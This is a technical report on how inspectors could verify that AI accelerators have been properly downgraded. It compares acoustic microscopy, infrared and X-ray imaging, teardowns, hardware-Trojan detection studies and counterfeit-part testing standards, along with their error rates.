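A gap of 0.1 μm barely changes how much material an X-ray beam crosses, so it hardly shows in an X-ray image. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues describe a test of X-ray imaging and SAM on the silver layers that hold down chips in power electronics. Both methods found voids, and X-ray imaging was quicker, but SAM could also detect flaws at the interfaces that X-rays might miss.

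Whitney's counterfeit cases are closer to what an arms control inspector would face. Five memory chips had passed visual inspection and CT, but SAM at 30 MHz revealed a patch of different material in the middle of each package. When analysts took the chips apart, they found that someone had etched a hole in each one to erase the memory, filled the hole with a similar epoxy and relabelled the chip as new. In another case, SAM showed fractures inside a part that counterfeiters had removed from its board by heating the board over a fire and hammering it.

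SAM has also helped to find faults in packages with HBM. *High-res 3D X-ray microscopy for non-destructive failure analysis*, by Md Zulkifli, Zee and colleagues, recommends locating the fault roughly with SAM and an electrical test first, so that the slow, detailed X-ray scan can cover a smaller area. In one of their cases, SAM showed an anomaly, an X-ray scan revealed a crack between a solder bump and a TSV, and a physical cross-section confirmed the crack. The same sequence could work for inspectors, although these engineers already knew that the part had failed.

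None of these studies scanned an accelerator before and after someone removed or replaced a memory stack, so applying SAM to downgraded accelerators is an inference from such cases. If an owner fitted a new stack, the heat might crack the resin around neighbouring parts, and fresh resin flowing into the narrow space under the stack might trap bubbles. SAM should show both if they were wide enough. It should also distinguish a memory stack from a solid block of silicon fitted to fill an empty position, because the block would return one echo from its underside and the stack would return a series of echoes.

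SAM would be much less useful for cut wires, which are mostly too narrow, and no use for fuse or firmware settings. A gap does not prove tampering, because resin can also separate after contamination, mechanical stress or sudden temperature changes, and a heavily used accelerator may have undergone many of these. Inspectors would need to compare their scans with scans of reference units that had been used similarly, or with a scan of the same unit made soon after the downgrade.

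### Why HBM stacks are difficult

The echoes from the top and bottom of a thin die arrive very close together, only 12 nanoseconds apart for a memory die about 50 μm thick. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues cite measurements in which echoes from underfill (the resin between a die and the surface below it) lasted 10 nanoseconds and echoes from solder lasted 30 nanoseconds. Echoes from neighbouring layers would therefore overlap. Md Zulkifli and colleagues warn that this overlap can hide real failures in stacked dies and produce false readings.

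The signal also weakens quickly with depth. By the figures above, each boundary between silicon and resin lets through about 75% of the energy. An echo from beneath one layer of resin has crossed four such boundaries and retains about 31%, and an echo from beneath seven layers would retain about 0.03%. This rough calculation ignores interference within the thin layers and the sound that solder bumps carry across them. An air gap near the top would hide nearly everything directly below it.

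A strongly focused lens also gives a sharp image at only one depth, so conventional SAM needs a separate scan for each interface, as Wolf and colleagues note. An HBM stack has at least eight dies, and therefore many interfaces to scan. To avoid the repeated scans, their group has tried the synthetic aperture focusing technique (SAFT), which uses a computer to refocus a single scan at different depths.

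SAFT works because a small flaw returns echoes to the transducer at several neighbouring positions, not just when it is directly above the flaw. Echoes received farther to the side arrive slightly later. For each point in the image, the computer corrects these delays and adds the signals. Echoes that came from that point reinforce one another, while the others tend to cancel. The operator must save the complete waveform at every position, but can choose the depth afterwards.

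The group applied the method to HBM in *Near-Field Synthetic Aperture Focusing Technique to enhance the inspection capability* (2023). Earlier versions could only reconstruct layers beyond the transducer's focus. The near-field version also handles layers in front of the focus, which allows normal working distances, higher frequencies and better resolution. The group compared transducers with different frequencies and focal lengths to find the best arrangement for a stack.

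In a 2025 paper, Wolf and colleagues tested the limits of the method by simulating a 180 MHz transducer focused 0.736 mm deep in silicon. The target was a delamination 50 μm square between silicon and copper. The reconstruction was clear at a depth of 0.6 mm and less clear at 0.4 mm. At 0.9 mm, beyond the focus, it lost contrast and showed the flaw as larger than it was. The simulated sample had a single layer of silicon, so it did not produce the overlapping echoes of a real stack. They say that experiments still have to confirm the results.

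Combining SAM with X-rays could make up for some of these weaknesses. In *Challenges and opportunities in non-destructive characterization of stacked IC packaging*, Varshney, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) used both methods on a multi-die package and compared their resolution and the size of the area each could analyse. According to Meshki Zadeh and colleagues, the study found that limited resolution, noise and difficulties of interpretation make it hard to locate defects in stacked dies and dense connections. Both methods have these limits, so combining them would not necessarily show what is happening deep inside a stack.

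Hybrid bonding may make inspection harder. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (2026) notes that its main defects, such as voids and delamination, are the kind SAM was designed to find, but they can be extremely small. Onto Innovation, which sells inspection equipment, proposes in *Buried Void Inspection in High Bandwidth Memory with Picosecond Laser Acoustics* (2026) using very short laser pulses to create and detect the sound, because traditional methods have difficulty detecting voids under a micrometre wide beneath silicon or metal.

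### Automated detection

Software can already identify some defects in SAM images very accurately. The highest figure in the review by Meshki Zadeh and colleagues is 99.71%, for a system that classified defects in flip chips (dies mounted face down on solder bumps). Its developers had few real images, so they added synthetic ones to train it. Another system, trained on 936 images to locate delamination in plastic packages, reached a mean average precision of 95.5%, a score that reflects both missed flaws and false alarms. A third was tested on GPU packages made with CoWoS, like the H100, but it only made the images clearer.

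If an accuracy of 99.71% applied to each joint separately, testing a package with 10,000 joints would produce about 29 wrong results. Accuracy also differs from sensitivity, the probability that the test flags a violating unit. Meshki Zadeh and colleagues complain that few studies in the field have systematically measured how often SAM detects a given flaw, and they call for tests on reference packages.

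Nobody has a large collection of scans of illegally restored accelerators to train software on. *Non-Destructive Defect Localization Based on Anomaly Detection in Acoustic Signals using Autoencoders* (2025) offers a way around this by training a neural network only on intact samples. The network learns to reproduce normal echoes, and a signal it reproduces badly counts as suspicious. An inspector could use properly downgraded reference units in place of the intact samples. However, *SAM Signal Deconvolution* (2026) reports that models trained on one SAM set-up perform poorly on others, because each transducer distorts the signal in its own way. Inspectors would need to use identical equipment everywhere or correct for the differences.

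Simple rules may also be easier to defend in a dispute. *A Comparative Evaluation of Rule‑Based and Deep Learning Approaches for SAM Inspection* found that deep learning did well on complicated defects, but fixed rules were more accurate where the area of a void decided whether a part passed. Governments could agree on a void-area threshold in advance.

### Water, lids and time

Yu immersed the sample completely in purified water with the dissolved air removed, then brushed away any bubbles under the lens. An owner may not want inspectors to do this to a $31,000 accelerator. Moisture can corrode metal, and water trapped in a package can turn to steam and crack it if someone later solders the board. Inspectors would have to dry each unit thoroughly, probably for hours in a warm oven, before anyone switched it on.

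Inspectors would have to remove the cooling hardware before acoustic microscopy, as they would before a fine X-ray scan. A metal lid is harder to deal with, because there may be air beneath it. *Quantitative TIM Coverage Analysis Using CSAM and 3D XRM for Advanced Packages* (2026) reports that ultrasound cannot penetrate the cavities under some lids. Removing the lid might damage the package or leave marks that a later inspector could mistake for tampering.

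Yu lists scanning times of 2 to 8 minutes for SAM and 30 minutes for X-ray tomography, in a table based partly on a SAM manufacturer's data. One C-scan can cover all the memory stacks in a package, since they sit at the same height. A stack of eight memory dies on a base die has nine levels of joints, counting the one at the interposer, so scanning each level separately would take 18 to 72 minutes at Yu's rates. SAFT might reduce that to a single scan plus computing time. Inspectors could dry many units at once, so the number of microscopes would probably limit their pace more than drying time.

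## Examining the circuits on a die, intact and by teardown

Package-level X-ray imaging and acoustic microscopy show how a package fits together, but not the transistors and fine wiring on its dies. An inspector might need to see these features to confirm that a die has the declared design, or that an owner has damaged part of it as claimed. Infrared light can show a die's larger blocks in seconds without harming it. Finer methods can show individual transistors, but they are slow and usually ruin the accelerator.

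### Infrared light through the back of a die

Silicon looks opaque because a photon of visible light has enough energy to free an electron in the crystal, which absorbs the photon. Freeing an electron takes about 1.12 electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of:

λ = 1,240/1.12 ≈ 1,107 nanometres (nm)

Light of a longer wavelength has too little energy for silicon to absorb and mostly passes through. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, places this gradual transition between 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where ordinary digital camera sensors still respond weakly. At 1,000 nm, about 10% of the light gets through 0.3 mm of silicon, and the sensor has perhaps a tenth of its peak sensitivity. The signal is therefore about 100 times weaker than in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can compensate.

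Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, lit the back of a die with 1,070 nm light and photographed the reflection from the metal layers nearest the transistors. The chip can stay on its circuit board, as long as nothing covers the silicon. The method suits an H100 fairly well because its compute die sits face down on the interposer, with its back towards the cooler. An inspector would have to remove the cooler and any lid, then clean the silicon. In each memory stack, only the top die would be visible, since its wiring would hide the dies below.

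One of Huang's photographs shows a die 8 mm wide from the 55 nm process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Smaller node numbers mean denser circuits, but they no longer match any dimension on the chip. The photograph shows memory blocks, the circuits that drive outside connections, and areas of denser and sparser logic. At the highest magnification, each pixel covered 1.13 μm, close to the resolution limit for this wavelength. A logic gate at the 28 nm node is about 0.8 μm tall, so individual gates are not visible.

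An inspector could use such a photograph to check that the number and arrangement of blocks match a reference unit. This should expose a different chip sold or declared under the same name. It should also reveal physical damage more than a few micrometres across, such as processing blocks that an owner had burned out with a laser. A block that a fuse has switched off would look normal. The photograph also would not show a change in doping (the traces of other elements that determine how a transistor behaves), which Huang notes is invisible to most inspection methods.

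The equipment is cheap enough to use on many units. Huang used consumer cameras and contrasts them with a laser-scanning instrument that costs roughly a million dollars. The method may not work on every future accelerator, because some new manufacturing processes put power wiring on the back of the die, and that metal would block the light.

### X-ray ptychography

Ptychography produces much finer X-ray images by using no lens. It needs an intense beam whose waves stay in step, usually from a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that generates X-rays by steering electrons around a ring.

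The beam strikes a small spot on the sample and scatters into a pattern on a detector. The detector records the pattern's brightness but not the phase of the waves (how far each one is through its cycle), so many different objects could explain the same pattern. To narrow the possibilities, the operator moves the sample slightly so that the next spot overlaps the previous one, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A computer then adjusts a trial image until it agrees with all the patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image, as in CT.

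The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has set the main records for imaging chips. In 2017 its researchers reached a resolution of 14.6 nm on an Intel processor made at the 22 nm node, and could follow every connection down to the transistors. But they first had to cut out a tiny piece that the beam could reach from all sides. The institute's *3D imaging for planar samples with zooming* describes how they later avoided this step by switching to laminography, which let them mount a full chip from the 16 nm node and image part of it at 18.9 nm.

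In that experiment, an overview scan of 300 by 300 μm took 30 hours at a resolution of 500 nm, and a fine scan of a disc 40 μm across took 60 hours (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020, *Chip Scan*). At these rates, scanning the eight square centimetres of an H100 compute die would take about 30 years at the overview resolution and more than 4,000 years at the fine resolution.

The current record is 4 nm, on a processor from the 7 nm node. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) explains that the researchers replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones. This let them measure and correct a slight wobble in the beam that had blurred earlier images. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory reduce to one. After the upgrade, Holler's *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography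 at the SLS* (January 2026) still gave 4 nm as the group's result for a semiconductor device.

Brighter beams should make scans much faster, but perhaps not fast enough for a whole die. Holler and colleagues estimated in 2020 that several improvements together could deliver 10,000 times as many usable X-rays, enough to scan one square millimetre at 50 nm in under 30 hours. At that rate, an H100 die would still take up to 24,000 hours, or nearly three years. The number of X-rays needed rises steeply with resolution, so the same 10,000-fold increase would improve the fine scan only from 19 nm to 2 nm in the same time.

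Computing can take longer than scanning. In *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022), Kang, Wu and colleagues scanned a 25 by 93 μm piece of a 16 nm chip in 12.5 hours, but eight GPUs then took 362 hours to turn the diffraction patterns into flat images. The group trained a neural network on parts of this chip to work from a twelfth as many angles. With the network, scanning and computing took 38 minutes in total for a smaller test strip. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), Kang, Jiang and colleagues reduced a 15.4-hour laminography job to 1.6 hours with a network that needed no previous examples.

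Both networks compensate for missing measurements with assumptions about what the circuit should look like. That could be a problem for an inspector looking for something that does not belong. If an accusation depended on one small feature, a full scan would be safer evidence.

Ptychography also requires more preparation than the term "non-destructive" suggests. The 2023 study used 6.2 kiloelectronvolt X-rays for laminography, and about 0.02 mm of silicon stops half the beam at that energy. A die 0.775 mm thick would stop practically all of it, so someone would have to remove the die from its package and grind away most of the silicon. *BeST* (2026) describes a recent scan of a 40 nm microcontroller in which the researchers also exposed the die and thinned it from the back. The circuits may survive the X-rays, but an accelerator prepared this way would not go back into service. The Paul Scherrer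 instrument also accepted chips of at most 1.2 by 1.2 cm, and an H100 die has more than five times that area.

In the same work, Holler and colleagues extracted the wiring pattern of one metal layer from their images and confirmed that its connections matched the design file. When they then put a false pattern into a small part of the file, their software found the mismatch. The experiment covered only a tiny part of one chip, so matching a whole layout remains the open problem that Baker and colleagues described.

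### Laboratory instruments

Few synchrotrons exist, and a government may not want to send disputed hardware to one in another country. *Nanoscale Three-Dimensional Imaging of Integrated Circuits* (Nakamura, Szypryt and colleagues, 2022) describes an alternative from NIST, the American standards agency, that occupies 1.65 by 1.30 metres.

It makes X-rays with the beam of an electron microscope. The operator coats the back of the chip with a platinum film 100 nm thick. The beam hits this film and produces X-rays from a spot about 100 nm wide, only about 10 μm from the circuits. With the detector 256 mm away, the magnification is about 25,000. Some electrons pass through the film and create X-rays deeper in the chip, which would blur the image. The original detector measured the energy of every X-ray so that the researchers could use only those typical of platinum.

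This worked on wires 160 nm wide in a chip from the 130 nm node, but slowly. In 2023, NIST said each scan took about three weeks and hoped to reduce that to less than an hour. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) replaced the detector's 240 sensors with a commercial model that has over four million pixels. With it, they scanned a region in just over 10 hours that had previously taken about 240 hours. Their analysis suggests that two hours would have given an image as good as the earlier one. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm.

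The scanned region measured about 25 by 10 μm, so covering one square millimetre would take 4,000 scans. This would take more than four years at the rate achieved, or 11 months at two hours per scan. The finest wires in an H100 are roughly 30 nm from one to the next, too close together to distinguish at this resolution, but the upper layers of wiring are much coarser and might show up well.

Although NIST presents the instrument as able to scan a whole chip without cutting it into pieces, Fonseca and colleagues had removed all but six of their sample's circuit layers and thinned the silicon behind them to 8.6 μm. The six layers had a combined thickness of 3.3 μm. An inspector who has to do this much damage might reasonably choose an electron microscope instead, which gives sharper images of an exposed surface.

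### Taking an accelerator apart

A teardown destroys evidence, so a careful technician first takes photographs, records the serial number and makes an X-ray image. The technician then removes the cooler, cuts the adhesive around any lid, and heats the package until its solder balls melt and it comes off the board.

An inspector can open the package by dissolving the resin around the dies with strong acid. Huang used acid to survey memory cards of the same brand and capacity, and found a wide variety of chips inside. Once an accelerator's package is open, the inspector could count the memory stacks, measure each die and look for the manufacturer's marks. A solid block of silicon in place of a memory stack should be easy to recognise.

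To check connections, the technician sets part of the package in clear epoxy, saws through it and polishes the cut face down to the right row of bumps. This cross-section shows each memory die, the TSVs and the microbumps, including any gap in the solder. It is probably the most direct evidence of whether a stack is connected. But it shows only one plane, and polishing further destroys what the inspector has just seen. To image the whole compute die as well, the technician would need to keep the saw away from it or use a second accelerator.

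The dies are hard to separate from the interposer because both solder and resin hold them in place. Technicians can dissolve the resin or grind away everything beneath the die. They then remove the die's layers by polishing and etching. An advanced die has a dozen or more layers of wiring above its transistors, and mapping all the connections requires photographing each layer before removing it. The surface has to stay extremely flat, because a slight tilt would expose different layers at opposite ends of the die.

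An inspector who needs to see only the transistors can take a shortcut by working from the back of the die. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study presented in 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues milled away most of the silicon from that side and dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, which exposed the lowest layer of the circuit. They then needed only one round of imaging, though it left the upper wiring unexamined.

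A scanning electron microscope (SEM) sweeps a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and measures how many scatter back. Dense metal scatters more of them, so it looks bright in the image. From the back of a chip, the vias, which are small vertical connections between the transistors and the wiring, appear as bright dots. Each image covers a tiny area, so capturing a whole die takes thousands of images, which software joins by matching their overlapping edges.

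Small errors in this stitching add up. Puschner and colleagues' combined image was slightly trapezoidal, so they had to correct its perspective before it would line up with the design file. The file gave the position and type of every standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that performs one logical operation. Software could then cut out the image of each cell and check it against others listed as the same type. Without the file, an inspector would have to compare the die with a reference unit, whose images would have their own dust and distortions.

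### Time and cost for an advanced die

Imaging takes most of the time. Puschner and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of a 28 nm chip. At that rate, imaging the transistor layer of an H100 compute die would take 30,000 hours, or almost three and a half years on one microscope.

With faster equipment, a beam that spends 100 nanoseconds on each 5 nm-wide pixel could cover the same die in about 37 days, not counting the time to move the sample or refocus. The images would occupy about 32 terabytes. Imaging 15 layers of wiring as well would raise the total to about a year and a half of beam time. Several microscopes could image different layers or pieces in parallel.

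Laboratories seldom publish prices for this work, so the estimates here are based on an assumed $100 per hour of microscope time. Imaging the transistor layer would cost about $90,000 at the faster rate and $3 million at the slower one. Preparation, analysis and the loss of the accelerator would add to the cost. Based on these rough figures, inspectors could probably afford full circuit imaging for a handful of units at most.

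A limited teardown, which involves opening a package, identifying its dies and cutting through one memory stack, would be far cheaper because it needs no image of the whole die. A well-equipped laboratory could probably finish in days. This would usually be enough to check a declaration about missing or disconnected memory.

### Searching for altered cells

The best test of circuit comparison comes from research on hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuits. Many companies have their chips made by an outside factory, where someone could alter the design before production. Puschner and colleagues tested how reliably an analyst could find such a change in the finished chip.

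The researchers split into two teams. The red team had four finished chips, made at the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm nodes. It could not alter the chips, so it altered their design files, which created the same kind of mismatch between chip and design as altering the chip would. It made ten changes at random positions in each file, four that added cells and six that replaced cells. The blue team received the files and microscope images of the chips but did not know where the changes were. The four files contained 40 changes among 3.4 million cells in total.

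The blue team found 37 of the 40 modifications. It detected all 16 added cells, because it only had to look for vias where the design file showed filler, which has no logical function. Replaced cells were harder to find, since the software had to distinguish one pattern of vias from another. The team found all 18 on the three older chips but only three of six on the 28 nm chip. There were also 517 false alarms, 360 of them on the 28 nm chip.

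Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nm. The researchers expected a clean room and a microscope designed for chips to improve the results. They did not know how many of the errors came from poor images and how many from cells that look alike.

### Cells that look alike

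Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to separate these explanations. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. Random noise largely disappeared, leaving a clean pattern for the type. They then compared types of equal width that perform different functions:

Similarity = matched vias/all vias in both cells

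Two vias match if they lie within half the node's minimum spacing of each other. If 12 of 16 vias match, for example, the similarity is 0.75. A similarity of 1 means the patterns are the same.

Most pairs were easy to tell apart, but five pairs at 28 nm, one at 40 nm and one at 90 nm had a similarity score of 1. The most similar pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output of the other. The average similarity was 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 at the older nodes, so the newest cells resembled each other more even with the noise removed.

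The group also built a detector from the metric. It flags a cell when another cell type's pattern fits the image clearly better than the declared type's pattern. The table compares the detector's results for replaced cells with those of the original study.

| Node | Area imaged | SEM time | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
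| 90 nm | 2.09 mm² | 34 h | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 mm² | 23 h | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 mm² | 53 h | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 mm² | 36 h | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new detector missed nothing, but its false alarms at 65 nm would make it hard to use there alone. Bright flaws in those images looked like vias. The older method, which compares the whole appearance of a cell, was less affected by them, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both. They say the new method produced fewer false alarms at three of the four nodes, but according to their figures it did so at only two.

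The detector missed none of the red team's replacements in 2023 because the team chose them at random, and all 24 left some visible difference. The same paper also reports replacements that the detector can't catch. Dorschel and colleagues tested the most similar pairs of cells directly, by checking images of one cell against the pattern of its partner. For pairs with matching patterns, the detector missed most or all of the substitutions. Even for random replacements, detecting all 24 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence.

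Images of this kind therefore cannot reveal that one cell has been swapped for another with the same visible features. Sharper images would not help if the vias really are in the same places. Photographing the lowest layer of wiring from the front would distinguish some pairs of cells but not others. Electron microscopy that shows doping could distinguish more, though Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole die. Holler and colleagues note that X-ray fluorescence, in which elements give off X-rays of characteristic energies, can also detect dopants.

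Chip designers could avoid the problem by not using these cells. At 28 nm, leaving out nine types of cell would eliminate all five matching pairs. That might be a sensible requirement for future accelerators that governments intend to inspect, but it would not help with existing ones.

### From 28 nm to current accelerators

These detection rates probably do not carry over to current accelerators. NVIDIA's H100 is made on a much later node than 28 nm and has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, although they had only one 28 nm chip and none from a smaller node. A speck of dust also covers more cells on a denser chip. Ptychography's record resolution of 4 nm shows that researchers can image circuits at the 7 nm node, but not that they could search a whole die and find an unknown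 change.

False alarms would be a problem even if accuracy stayed the same. The new detector wrongly flagged 91 of about 1.47 million cells at 28 nm, or 0.006%. Assuming eight transistors per cell, an H100 has ten billion cells, so the same rate would produce about 620,000 false alarms. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 1,700 hours, roughly a working year.

However, most owners of downgraded accelerators could not make the kind of change these studies looked for. A focused ion beam can cut or join a few wires on a finished chip, but standard cells can only be swapped at the factory, as the red team's use of altered files illustrates. The threat is more relevant to a state that makes its own accelerators, or that could order a special die to pass off as a downgraded one.

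Checking that a processing block is disabled is much easier than finding an altered cell, because the declaration tells the inspector where to look. Each of the H100's 144 blocks covers more than a square millimetre and contains millions of cells. If the owner has physically destroyed a block, an infrared photograph might be enough to show it. If a fuse has disabled it, the inspector can concentrate on the fuse. An altered cell, by contrast, is less than a micrometre tall, could be anywhere among billions, and may differ from the declared one in a way the inspector did not expect.

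### A teardown of a controlled chip

Teardowns have already produced evidence about AI hardware under export controls. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for commercial clients, examined samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C AI accelerator. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had found compute dies made by TSMC and HBM2E, an older generation of HBM, from Samsung and SK Hynix. American rules had restricted TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020, so the dies' origin mattered to governments as well as competitors.

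This finding did not require checking every cell, because a die's size, markings, layout and the way its layers are built can identify its manufacturer. An inspector could use the same features to identify the memory in a downgraded accelerator. But examining the silicon could not establish when Huawei had obtained the parts or through whom, which would take order and shipping records.

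## Reference units and error rates in counterfeit testing

Analysts can recognise a die from TSMC or Samsung only if they already know what such dies look like. An inspector checking a downgraded accelerator also needs something to compare it with, and an estimate of how often the comparison gives the wrong answer. Electronics buyers have faced both problems for years because some brokers sell used, rejected or relabelled chips as new. The buyers' testing standards provide well-developed procedures that an inspector could use, but little evidence about error rates.

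### How buyers check a suspect part

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the two main standards on counterfeit parts. AS6081 covers how independent distributors can avoid selling them, and AS6171 covers how laboratories test for them. The *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) is mainly for parts that nobody can trace to the original manufacturer.

According to PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for accrediting laboratories, the test sequence starts with the cheapest, easiest and most effective tests and builds on their results. A technician reads the paperwork, looks over every part in the batch and examines a sample under a microscope. Solvents and scraping can show whether someone has resurfaced a part to hide its old label. X-ray fluorescence identifies the metals on the outside, and an ordinary X-ray image shows the size of the die. The technician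 then opens some packages to read the markings on the dies, and tests other parts electrically.

Opening a package destroys the part. Visual checks, X-rays, acoustic microscopy and electrical tests normally do not, although solvents can strip the label from a genuine part.

The level of risk determines how much of this testing a laboratory does. Azarian (2022), in *SAE AS6171*, describes five risk tiers, from very low to critical, based on how likely the part is to be counterfeit and how much harm its failure could do. For a complex chip at moderate risk, the standard's sample plan has ten tests, from a visual check of the full batch to opening packages, but does not include acoustic microscopy. Laboratories also use this plan when they have no information about the risk.

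After the visual check, laboratories test only a sample. AS6171 has one sampling table for batches of more than 200 parts and another for smaller batches, and neither allows any failures. A single suspect part stops the testing, and the customer decides whether to continue with a larger sample or test the whole batch. This zero-failure rule suits buyers because they can often return the batch.

ACT's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081* (2017) lists several tests that only AS6171 required at the time, including electrical testing. ACT is a laboratory that sells these tests, but it reasons sensibly that a chip that failed the manufacturer's own checks has genuine markings and may look perfect, so an electrical test may be the only way to expose it. SAE revised AS6081 in *Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023), so the two standards may be closer now.

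### Military destructive analysis

Military and space programmes routinely cut parts open, even when they have no reason to suspect the supplier. *Destructive Physical Analysis (DPA) of Electronic Components* (Lilani, Devaney and colleagues, 2025) describes the American standard for this work, MIL-STD-1580. Analysts check a production batch's design, materials and workmanship, and look for changes in them.

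The minimum sample is 2% of the batch or five units, whichever is greater, capped at 30 units. A batch of 1,000 accelerators would lose 20, and a batch of 1,500 or more would lose 30. At about $31,000 for an unmodified H100, 30 units would be worth up to $930,000. Lilani and colleagues say the most common sample is only one to five units, depending on the price of the part. Such small samples work best for faults that affect most of a batch, such as a bad material. They could easily miss a few accelerators that an owner had left unmodified.

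Analysts also check one method against another. If an acoustic scan suggests that layers have separated, they soak the part in fluorescent dye, cut through it and look under ultraviolet light for dye in the gap. An inspector could use this test on an accelerator to tell whether a suspicious feature was a real gap or an artefact, but it would destroy the unit.

### The 2012 undercover purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, ran a similar sequence of tests on parts from online sellers. For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), its investigators set up a fictitious company, joined two trading platforms and bought 16 military-grade parts. Seven orders were for rare or obsolete parts, and five were for real parts with dates after production had ended. Sellers also filled the other four orders, which were for part numbers that had never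 existed.

GAO sent the first twelve purchases to a commercial laboratory, SMT Corp., which judged all of them to be suspect counterfeits. The table shows how many parts failed each test. Some solvent tests did not suit every part.

| Test | What it examines | Purchases that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Markings, surfaces and metal leads | 12 of 12 |
| Electron microscopy of the exterior | Signs of sanding or re-marking | 10 of 12 |
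| Opening the package | Die markings and layout | 9 of 12 |
| X-ray fluorescence | Elements in the leads | 6 of 12 |
| Ordinary solvents and scraping | False surfaces and weak markings | 4 of 6 |
| Stronger solvent | Tougher false surfaces | 3 of 4 |
| X-ray imaging | Die size and internal layout | 3 of 12 |
| Package dimensions | Fit with industry specifications | 1 of 12 |
| Solderability | Whether the leads take solder | 1 of 12 |

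X-ray imaging identified only three purchases as counterfeit, probably because many of the fakes contained dies of about the right size with the wrong markings, which X-rays do not show. A missing memory stack would be much easier to detect.

These figures are not true detection rates, because the laboratory used the same tests to decide that the parts were counterfeit, although manufacturers' records supported some of its verdicts. The results include no genuine parts, so they don't show how often the laboratory would have rejected one by mistake. GAO also chose from among the sellers with the lowest prices, who may have supplied unusually crude fakes.

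### How well a set of tests covers the defects

AS6171 includes a way to estimate the strength of a test plan in advance. It lists 69 defects that can point to a counterfeit, such as a damaged terminal, traces of an old marking or a missing wire, and considers how confidently the tests would detect each one. More than one test may be able to find the same defect. If the tests make mistakes independently, the probability that at least one of them finds it is:

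P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Two tests with detection probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would have a combined probability of 0.8 if they failed independently. The real figure could be lower, because the same problem can make both tests fail. A metal lid, for instance, interferes with both fine X-ray imaging and ultrasound.

The standard's main measure, counterfeit defect coverage, is the average confidence of detection across all the defects relevant to a type of part. Azarian gives 65% as the target for moderate risk. Tests that meet this target would not necessarily catch 65% of counterfeits, because a crude fake might have ten defects and be almost certain to fail, while a good one might have a single defect that the tests cannot find.

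The average can also hide gaps in coverage. A plan that detected nine defects with 72% confidence and never detected a tenth would still average 65%. Laboratories therefore have to report which defects their tests miss entirely and which they cover below the target.

Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014) surveyed detection methods in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, two years before SAE issued AS6171. They warned that the problem was under-researched, although a few testing standards already existed.

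The most serious gap for an arms control inspector is that SAE International's *Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), which defines the coverage measure, does not address how well tests detect tampered devices. Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible for AS6171, described a proposed list of signs of tampering that included hardware changes to a die and unexpected firmware behaviour. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026) reported in April 2026 that a full revision of AS6171 was still in progress. By then, a new method for analysing circuits recovered from a chip had received no disapprovals in a committee ballot.

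### Measuring misses and false alarms

The best way to measure a laboratory's error rates is to send it parts without revealing their true condition. AS6171 requires laboratories to show that they can identify known counterfeits, and comparisons between laboratories are one accepted way to do this. But in 2022 Azarian wrote that the field still needed unbiased data on how well the tests work.

Puschner and colleagues could count both misses and false alarms in their circuit comparison because another team had planted the changes. Inspectors could run a similar trial on accelerators. One team would prepare a mix of properly downgraded units and units it had restored, and another would examine them without knowing which were which.

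If the inspectors in such a trial caught all 59 restored units, they could say with 95% confidence that the test's sensitivity was at least 95%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To show with the same confidence that the test wrongly flags fewer than 1% of compliant units, they would need to examine about 300 of them without a false alarm. Automated classifiers would need the same kind of trial.

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 accelerators are violating units, and that a test detects 95% of violating units but wrongly flags 2% of compliant ones. On average, it would flag 9 or 10 violating units and 20 compliant ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A different test on the flagged units could remove many of these false alarms, provided that it did not wrongly flag the same compliant units.

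### Why a difference need not mean tampering

An inspector can draw the wrong conclusion from even a perfect image, because genuine units of the same product differ. Manufacturers revise their dies, move production between factories and buy components from several suppliers. The assorted chips in Huang's memory cards are an example.

Accelerators probably vary too. HBM stacks from different suppliers may look different in an X-ray image. The blocks a manufacturer disables can differ from one H100 to the next, and years of heat and handling add further differences. A single reference unit would show none of this variation, so an inspector who relied on one might mistake a different supplier's memory for tampering.

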